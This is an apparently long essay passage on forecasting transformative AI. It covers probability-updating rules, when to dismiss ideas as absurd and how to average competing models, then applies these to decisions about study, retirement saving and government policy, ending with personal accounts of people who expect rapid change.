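
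A pair of estimates can contain the same mistake even when each looks sensible. A forecaster might give a 65% chance that people will build dangerously capable AI by 2070, and a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe by then. Together these imply a risk of just under 8% if people do build it. If he knows he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warrants once such AI existed, he needs to change one of the numbers.

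The rule also limits how much anyone can expect to be converted. Suppose you give a claim 2% and think it more than 50% likely that you will one day give it 4%. Those cases alone add more than 2% to the average, and the others can't pull it back down because a probability is never negative. You should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that your probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. In general,

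chance that your probability ever rises x-fold ≤ 1 ÷ x

People who give transformative AI a very low probability are also committed, perhaps without realising it, to thinking they are unlikely to see evidence that would raise it much. Suppose that in December 2024 someone gave transformative AI this century a 1% chance, but would have gone up to 20% on learning that AI had solved a Millennium problem. Researchers surveyed that month gave a median date of about 2054 for such a solution. If she agreed with them, she saw at least an even chance of ending up at 20%, so she should already have been at 10% or more. She could have kept her 1% by giving the solution less than a 5% chance, or by deciding beforehand that it wouldn't change her estimate much. The same reasoning applies to believers. Someone who is 99% sure of a transformation can give at most a 10% chance that their confidence will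 ever fall to 90%.

People can also expect to grow more confident in something that will probably never happen. If a patient has an 80% chance of being approved for an operation that kills one patient in ten, her risk of dying from it is 8%. That risk will probably rise to 10% when the doctors approve her, then fall to zero when she recovers. Similarly, someone who thinks very capable AI is likely but rapid social change after it is unlikely should expect to become somewhat more convinced of a transformation as AI improves, and less convinced later if daily life stays the same.

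A jump from 8% to 50% would need another explanation. Either she has learned something she had thought very unlikely, or the 8% was a bad estimate. If the estimate was bad, she should correct it at once, because raising it gradually to look consistent would only prolong the error.

Some people's estimates swing with whatever they read last. For someone who follows the rule, the chance of going from 20% to 30% is at most two in three, and the chance of then falling back to 20% is at most seven in eight. The chance of ten such round trips is at most

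(2/3 × 7/8)^10 ≈ 0.5%

A person whose estimate has swung back and forth ten times in one winter is almost certainly reacting to whichever considerations happen to be on her mind. The average of her estimates over the winter is probably a better guide than the latest one.

### When a convincing argument proves nothing

All this assumes that her reasoning deserves more trust than her gut. People who have been talked into nonsense will doubt that. Scott Alexander describes such an experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He changed his approach after reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's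 orbit, and each offered evidence that seemed unanswerable. They could not all be correct, so he concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and should believe the professors of archaeology.

Alexander points out that this is sound Bayesian reasoning. If false theories sound just as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a Bayes factor of 1 and should leave the prior unchanged. A small difference would raise the prior only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled advocates can make 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones sound convincing to an outsider. The factor is about 1.1, and a prior of 5% rises to less than 6%.

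He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the rule mainly where he knows little and the arguments are notoriously deceptive. He also concedes that people who never learn this caution, though more likely to become cranks or terrorists, are the only ones who can discover that a belief everyone shares is wrong.

Long arguments about what a superintelligent machine would want, or how quickly it would remake the world, come close to being such a subject, because few people can check them and clever writers have spent years polishing them. But computer-checked proofs and METR's measurements don't depend on anyone's eloquence. Deferring to experts also gives a different result here than in archaeology. AI researchers, economists and forecasters disagree by decades about the dates and by large factors about the effects, and hardly any of these groups puts the probability of a transformation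 near zero. Someone who defers to the experts instead of judging the arguments will therefore end up very uncertain, with no grounds for dismissing the idea.

One side of a debate can have more arguments even when everyone is honest. A neuroscientist who thinks human-level AI is centuries away will probably spend an afternoon on the subject, while someone who finds the danger convincing may work on it for twenty years. The believers will then have prepared answers to every common objection, while the doubters will have none to the believers' arguments. Biologists are similarly unprepared for creationists' arguments, and the biologists are right, so having more prepared arguments shows very little about which side is correct.

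An argument with many steps adds a further distortion. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each one nine out of ten of the remaining readers agree while the rest give up. Only about 35% accept the conclusion. The believers can answer each doubter separately and truthfully say that most people find his objection weak. They may never notice that about two-thirds of readers rejected the argument at some step. Moving to a city where most of their friends are believers makes this even harder to notice, and people who leave their old surroundings tend to adopt the beliefs of their new ones, whether or not those beliefs are true.

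### How much a sceptic can dispute

Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Such a sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and doesn't call today's systems fancy auto-complete, predict that progress will soon hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. The sceptic's doubts begin with a low prior, because crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

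But Williams also acknowledges that this scepticism can establish little. He knows of no conclusive argument against a rapid transformation, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the believers may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The best sceptical arguments are only about speed and scale, so they don't refute the claim that AI will take over more of its own development and change the world as a result.

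If enthusiasts expect AI to transform the world in five years and are wrong about the speed by a factor of five, the transformation still arrives in 25 years, within a generation. A doubter who gives a transformation by 2051 a very low probability has to show that it will be much slower than that, or that it will be smaller than an industrial revolution. The evidence that new technologies spread slowly supports both claims to some extent, but it doesn't come close to proving either.

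Other sceptics go further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport flatly denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. A claim about the limits of what they can build needs stronger support than a claim about how fast they can build it. Even if he is right, AI could transform the world without being superintelligent.

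The Swedish philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030 are baseless because nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than people. If anyone could, they would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument would rule out predicting any invention. He compares it with a passage by the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in which a Stone Age planner who can foresee the wheel already knows how to make one. Yet people sometimes do predict inventions. In 2021, Kokotajlo described the AI of 2024 fairly accurately without knowing how to build it. Hattiangadi's point is a good reason to distrust precise dates, since a missing step may take two years or forty, but it does not justify a probability near zero.

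### "That's absurd"

If a forecaster had announced every 25 years for the past 10,000 years that no great transition was about to begin, he would have been right 398 times out of 400, missing only farming and industry. Few experts are right that often, but his forecasts would have been useless because he would have given the same answer whatever was happening around him.

His rule is reasonable as a prior, but it does harm when people mistake it for expertise. Suppose a listener starts by giving a transition a 0.5% chance, then asks five specialists, who all say it won't happen. If they have studied the evidence separately, she should lower her figure, but if they all privately rely on the rule that such things never happen, she should stay at 0.5%, because her figure already accounts for that rule.

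In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022), Alexander considers when it is fair to dismiss an idea as absurd. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was being lazy. He answers that a more careful argument would also have relied on a judgment of absurdity. If he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he had checked that too, he would have been assuming that they weren't hiding some amazing construction method. Everyone has to stop checking at some point, and it is hard to know when.

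He quotes Yudkowsky, who says when a feeling of absurdity should give way. One case is when people know the underlying laws. Things normally fall, but if you can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, you should believe the calculation. Another is when the visible features of everyday life are changing, as they usually do over fifty years. In 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic by radio. Yudkowsky adds that, as far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth-century developments that would once have sounded absurd broke conservation of energy. An objection based on a physical constraint, such as how long concrete takes to cure, therefore deserves much more respect than one based on how strange a prediction sounds.

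Yudkowsky also claims that over the last few centuries, people who cried "absurd" did worse than if they had said "I don't know". That is doubtful, and a common scoring rule shows what it would take. The penalty for each forecast is

penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Under logarithmic scoring, saying "I don't know", taken as 50%, earns a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the prediction comes true. Saying "absurd", taken as 1%, earns a penalty of 4.6 if the prediction comes true and 0.01 if it doesn't. Saying "absurd" therefore does worse on average only if more than about 15% of the predictions that people call absurd come true. Nobody seems to have counted how many do, and the rate can't be estimated from famous mistakes like de Forest's.

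Alexander suggests keeping track of your own predictions. If a third of the things you give a 1% chance happen, you are calling things absurd too readily. He also suggests asking why an idea came to your attention. You can dismiss the guess that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing supports it. A government's plan to spend $500 billion on a building does need explaining, and his explanation is a megalomaniac king whose advisers are afraid to object. He admits that he hates this kind of argument. A doubter can say that the heads of AI companies exaggerate to raise money, but that doesn't explain why people with good forecasting records and no stake in the companies also take the idea seriously.

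### Two models and their weights

A person may end up with two views and be unable to reject either. One, based on recent AI progress, gives a 50% chance of transformation within 25 years. The other, based on the slow history of ambitious research, gives 6%, the same figure that semi-informative priors based on calendar years give for human-level AI.

This is a different problem from updating a prior. When she updates, she has one view of how the world works and asks how much a new fact should change it. Here she has two complete forecasts and doubts which to use. As with competing reference classes, she can average them, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. With 60% on the first model,

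0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 6% ≈ 32%

One can treat the gut feeling in the same way, as a model in which life goes on much as before, and give it some weight without letting it override the other models.

Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead. Odds of 1 to 1 have a logarithm of 0, and odds of 6 to 94 have a logarithm of about −2.75. The weighted average is −1.10, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 3, or 25%. If exactly one of the two models is right and the weights are her probabilities for each, the laws of probability require averaging the probabilities. Averaging log-odds is a way to pool the opinions of advisers who may each know something the other doesn't, and it gives extreme opinions more influence. If the sceptical model gave one in a million instead of 6%, averaging the probabilities would still give 30%, but averaging log-odds would give 0.4%. Anyone who averages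 log-odds therefore has to be sure that no adviser is wildly overconfident.

Neither method removes the disagreement:

| Weight on the model that gives 50% | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 37% |
| 60% | 32% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 16% |
| 20% | 15% | 10% |

Two people who accept both models as they stand can still arrive at 41% and 15% if they disagree about how much weight to give each one. The track records of past forecasters help a little in choosing the weights. They support giving fairly high weight to the first model's forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, and less to its forecasts of how AI will affect everyone else.

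New evidence should also change the weights. If something happens that was twice as likely under the first model as under the second, weights of 60 to 40 become 120 to 40, or 75% to 25%, and the combined probability rises to 39%.

She may update only once on each piece of evidence. If she chose 60% after hearing about the proofs of 2026, her weights already reflect them, and so does the 50% if she built that model from recent progress. If she then multiplied the odds of the combined 32% by 3 for the same proofs, she would get 59%, and much of the rise would come from double counting. Sceptics make the same mistake if they lower the 6% because crazy things rarely happen, since that figure already reflects how rare such successes are. Alexander worried that his own post might lead to double counting if readers who already thought Neom silly took his agreement as further evidence.

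She can check whether her weights are reasonable by calculating the Bayes factor they imply. Going from 6% to 32% takes a factor of about 7.5, so by choosing weights of 60 and 40, she has in effect assigned that factor to all the evidence about AI that the first model includes and the second leaves out. If she thinks the evidence deserves a factor of only 2, she has given the first model too much weight, and if she thinks it deserves 20, she has given it too little.

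People will not all choose the same weights. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, expects that we will never agree on subtle questions about priors. She values science because it can produce evidence strong enough to make those differences unimportant. Suppose the two people who gave the first model 80% and 20% saw evidence 100 times more likely under that model than under the other. Their combined estimates would then be 50% and 48%, with each model's own estimate unchanged.

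Science reaches conclusions slowly because it excludes much useful evidence. Cotra compares it to a court, which won't hear rumours about where the defendant was, although a detective would be foolish to ignore them. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. By Cotra's reckoning, scientists took about another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

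## How can one plan for both a changed world and a familiar one?

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of transformation within 25 years still has to decide whether to start a degree and how much to pay into a pension. The world will either change or stay familiar, and if it changes, her plans may turn out very differently depending on whether that happens in year 3 or year 23.

### A range of dates

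Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that nobody should plan around a single date. Someone who knew only his median of 2038 would miss how wide his range is, with about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He also suspects that most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

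He makes the same point with Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, before Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier. It gave a 28% chance that very capable AI would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have ignored a 65% chance that it would arrive at some other time.

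The right preparations depend on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes in 2028, today's companies and politicians will probably still be in charge. If it comes in 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment may have made AI a central political issue. A plan built around today's leaders would then be useless, but there would have been time to found a research field or negotiate a treaty.

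After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord thought it was too late to write another, which he now considers a mistake. A book needs about five years to have much effect, so a one-in-five chance of being too late leaves it with 80% of its expected value. A project that could do ten times as much good as a quicker one is worth choosing even if the risk that transformative AI arrives early halves its value. One reason to favor quicker work is that few people work on AI safety now, so an extra person may achieve more today than later. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

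In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that individuals need not prepare for every possible AGI arrival date themselves, as long as somebody is working on each one. That makes sense for people with a shared goal, because one person's treaty can still succeed if another's emergency plan proves unnecessary. It is much less helpful for planning a pension, because people can't count on someone else's savings to pay their rent.

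### Six years of study

Suppose a woman can take a six-year course and then work for 30 years at higher pay, or start work now and earn ordinary pay for 36 years. Leave out fees and interest, and assume that earnings stop mattering once transformation comes. If it has the same chance p of arriving each year, and q = 1 − p, she can weight each year's pay by the chance that it will still matter:

years of pay that count if she works now = 1 + q + … + q^35 = (1 − q^36) ÷ p

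years of pay that count if she studies first = q^6 + … + q^35 = (q^6 − q^36) ÷ p

Dividing the first total by the second and subtracting 1 gives the rise in pay that the course must bring to break even:

| Yearly chance of transformation | Chance within 25 years | Years of pay that count, working now | Years of pay that count, studying first | Rise in pay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36 | 30 | 20% |
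| 1% | 22% | 30.4 | 24.5 | 24% |
| 2% | 40% | 25.8 | 20.1 | 28% |
| 5% | 72% | 16.8 | 11.5 | 46% |
| 10% | 93% | 9.8 | 5.1 | 92% |

A one-in-three chance within 25 years is about 1.6% a year, which raises the required increase in her pay from 20% to about 27%. That will seldom change the decision. Ordinary interest matters more, because discounting future pay at 3% a year raises the required increase to 33% even without AI. At 10% a year, however, the course has to nearly double her pay.

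The same calculation shows the problem with planning around a single date. If she took Ord's median and assumed that transformation would certainly come in 2038, she would be comparing twelve years of ordinary pay with six years of higher pay, so the course would have to double her earnings to break even. Under a rough curve through all the points of Ord's forecast, it would have to raise them by only about 40%, because the curve includes many futures in which she would use the degree for decades.

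### Would money stop mattering?

Elon Musk has said that if his predictions about AI and robots are right, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant" because everyone will have a "universal high income" (Market Realist, *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement*). Few people could afford to stop saving if he turned out to be wrong. Fortune (2026), covering the same remark, cited a survey in which fewer than half of respondents could meet a $2,000 expense from savings.

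*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues the opposite, that AI lets the owners of data centres and software replace workers, so money can buy more of the work only people could once do, while a worker's labour earns less. Maresca (2025) models this idea in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. When AI takes over a job in the model, the wage goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer gets a 10% larger share.

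People in the model therefore compete to save beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Since everyone saves more, nobody gets ahead, and they all give up spending for nothing. This competition depends on Maresca's assumption that the rich will get a larger share of the gains. If a government instead divided the gains equally, the competition would disappear from the model, but savers today cannot know how the gains will be divided.

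The value of the course is uncertain too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for any task whose results are cheap to measure will fall towards the cost of the computing power that can do it, however much education the task used to require. It also predicts that people will keep an advantage in work whose aims are unclear or whose results take years to appear, and in expert checking of AI output. A degree could therefore lose its value long before the world is transformed, or gain value if it trains her to catch AI's mistakes.

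If pay after a transformation matters half as much as pay before it, the pay rise she needs falls from 92% to 30% when the yearly chance of transformation is 10%, and from 28% to 23% when it is 2%. Someone who expects a transformation soon may therefore learn more about her decision by thinking about who will earn money afterwards than by refining her estimate of when it will happen.

### Preparing for a change that never comes

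In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven, young analysts at the American military research institute RAND, turned down its very generous pension plan because they had seen secret estimates of Soviet strength and did not expect to live long enough to collect. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes the story from Ellsberg's memoir. The estimates were wrong, the war they expected did not come, and Ellsberg lived to be 92.

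Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made a similar choice. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within ten years, and that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about a decade. His choice is consistent with his forecast, but it does not follow that someone who shares it should save nothing.

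If $10,000 grows at 5% a year after inflation, it becomes about $43,000 in thirty years. Judged by expected dollars alone, saving it is worthwhile if the saver has at least a 23% chance of being alive and needing the money then. The true threshold is lower for someone with no other savings, because $43,000 would matter far more to them in a penniless retirement than $10,000 does now. A reader replying to Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, argued similarly that even a person who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, since in that case they have their whole life ahead of them.

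AI could transform the world without causing a catastrophe. If it makes everyone rich, someone who saved will have missed some holidays unnecessarily, but could probably take better ones afterwards. If wealth decides who shares in the gains, they will be glad of the savings. They would have done clearly better to spend the money only if the change kills them or wipes out what they own.

In *How to plan for a radically uncertain future?*, a parent describes his shock at noticing that he expected a radically different world within 15 years but had planned his pension, suburban property and children's schooling for a familiar one. He gave less than a 1% chance that the pension would mean anything when he could draw it. That is much more confident than the forecasts of people who study the subject. Even Kokotajlo, in early 2026, left at least a 10% chance that AI would not match top experts before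 2050. The parent's plans may have been a better hedge than he realised, although he had not chosen them as one.

### Being caught unprepared

A household that spends all its income and loses its main wage to AI may have to sell its home within months. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* argues for saving less if transformative AI is near, except for people who expect to lose their jobs to it. They need savings, but being able to change direction quickly is even more important for them.

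The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, which used surveys from December 2024 and December 2025, found that American workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. Economists would normally expect worried people to save more. The most likely explanation is lack of money, since 35% of workers who could afford less than they could a year earlier expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could still afford the same things. The result is therefore poor evidence that workers have given up on the future.

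Governments can compare the two errors with a simple rule. A precaution is worth taking if

chance of the event × loss that the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

An evacuation plan that costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm in a disaster is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. This calculation counts only the harm that the plan would prevent. Ord points out that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, but even that doesn't justify a measure that wouldn't reduce the risk.

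Ord imagines a mayor whose town lies beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect at least ten quiet years. The mayor cannot simply pick the answer he likes. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so he needs an evacuation plan now, but he should also start on the earthworks in case he has ten years. Ord thinks governments still give far too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive early. Waiting for the experts to agree is not a solution, because by the time they do, only crude emergency measures may be possible.

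Economists have begun to plan public finances in this way. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, work through several long-term scenarios for the United States, with different combinations of faster productivity growth, job losses, inequality and income shifting from workers to owners. They estimate how each would affect the federal debt and consider how the government might respond.

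Many popular policies suit only one kind of future. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favour targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining works if there are other jobs for displaced workers, but it would achieve little if AI could do those jobs too. A basic income would help in that case, but paying one for thirty years before it was needed would be extremely expensive. An automatic rise in unemployment benefits when joblessness passes a set level would cost little in a familiar world and could start within weeks in a changed one.

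### Choices that suit both worlds

Some personal choices are good whatever happens with AI. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism*, by a writer born in 2004 who expects to live to see superintelligence, recommends looking after one's health and relationships and avoiding dangers such as reckless driving. Someone who dies in a road accident could miss great improvements in medicine a few years later. The writer admits that perfect health may matter less if AI cures nearly every disease, but would stay healthy in case that takes much longer. Savings to cover a few months' living expenses and skills that several employers want are also useful in either world.

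Irreversible choices need much stronger evidence. Nielsen mentions a report that AI researchers have taken up smoking to show their faith that AI will cure cancer in time to save them. If the cure comes twenty years later than they expect, they can't undo having smoked. Leaving school without qualifications or cutting off sceptical friends is also hard to reverse, though not impossible.

The six-year course is easier to reverse than it looks from the sums, because she can leave after two years if AI starts doing the work she is training for. She would then lose two years' pay instead of six. A course that awards a useful qualification halfway through is therefore safer than one that awards nothing until the end, and she might accept a somewhat lower final salary in exchange. Working first also keeps the choice open, if the university will still take her later.

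### Living with a short forecast

A few people who expect transformation soon have written about how it feels. These are personal accounts by people who chose to publish, and they are not evidence of whether the forecasts are right.

Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, describes living in two worlds. In the Slow World there is always next year, while in the Fast World only a few years are left. She can bear the Fast World for minutes or hours before her mind pulls back. She calls this retreat a form of denial but defends it. She thinks people who work on the dangers of AI should work in the Fast World but not live there.

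Her main reason is other people. When a friend gets engaged, being happy for them means imagining decades of marriage, and she does not want to be silently counting down the years. She also fears coming to pity strangers on their way to school or work, as though their efforts were futile and only she knew it. That would be arrogant, and especially embarrassing if she were wrong. Believing that time is short can also lead people to spend money or drink in ways they later regret. And she prefers an unhurried life, with coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend.

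Sarah finds support in C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, people would be playing tennis rather than cowering. Soares cites the same essay but would rather people were lobbying their governments for arms treaties.

Coming to feel a belief that one already holds intellectually can be harmful. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student describes how he came to feel, rather than merely think, that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. Over about six months he became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and postponed his exams. He did examine his beliefs about AI more closely, but he judged that this benefit was small and did not justify the harm. He warns that his case may be unusual, since he has a history of obsessive rumination, had other troubles at the time, and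 had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay had prompted the post, replied that whether a gut feeling is accurate and how to handle it in practice are separate questions that both need attention.

George Rosenfeld helps direct grants on AI and other catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In April 2026 he explained his work to his friends and family in a letter, which he later published as *A personal letter on transformative AI*. He told them that his best guess was that the world would soon change radically, and that keeping this view to himself felt strange and lonely. He acknowledged that most economists and policymakers disagreed with him, that AI had not yet automated many jobs, and that he did not find it very useful in his own. He also thought that humanity would more likely than not avoid the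 worst outcomes.

He advised his family to learn more, form their own views and prepare to make their voices heard, for example by writing to a political representative. He reassured readers who might want to work on the problem themselves that many people without technical training, including him, had done so. If he were wrong, his family would lose little by having followed most of this advice. He admitted that he might one day look back on the letter and cringe.
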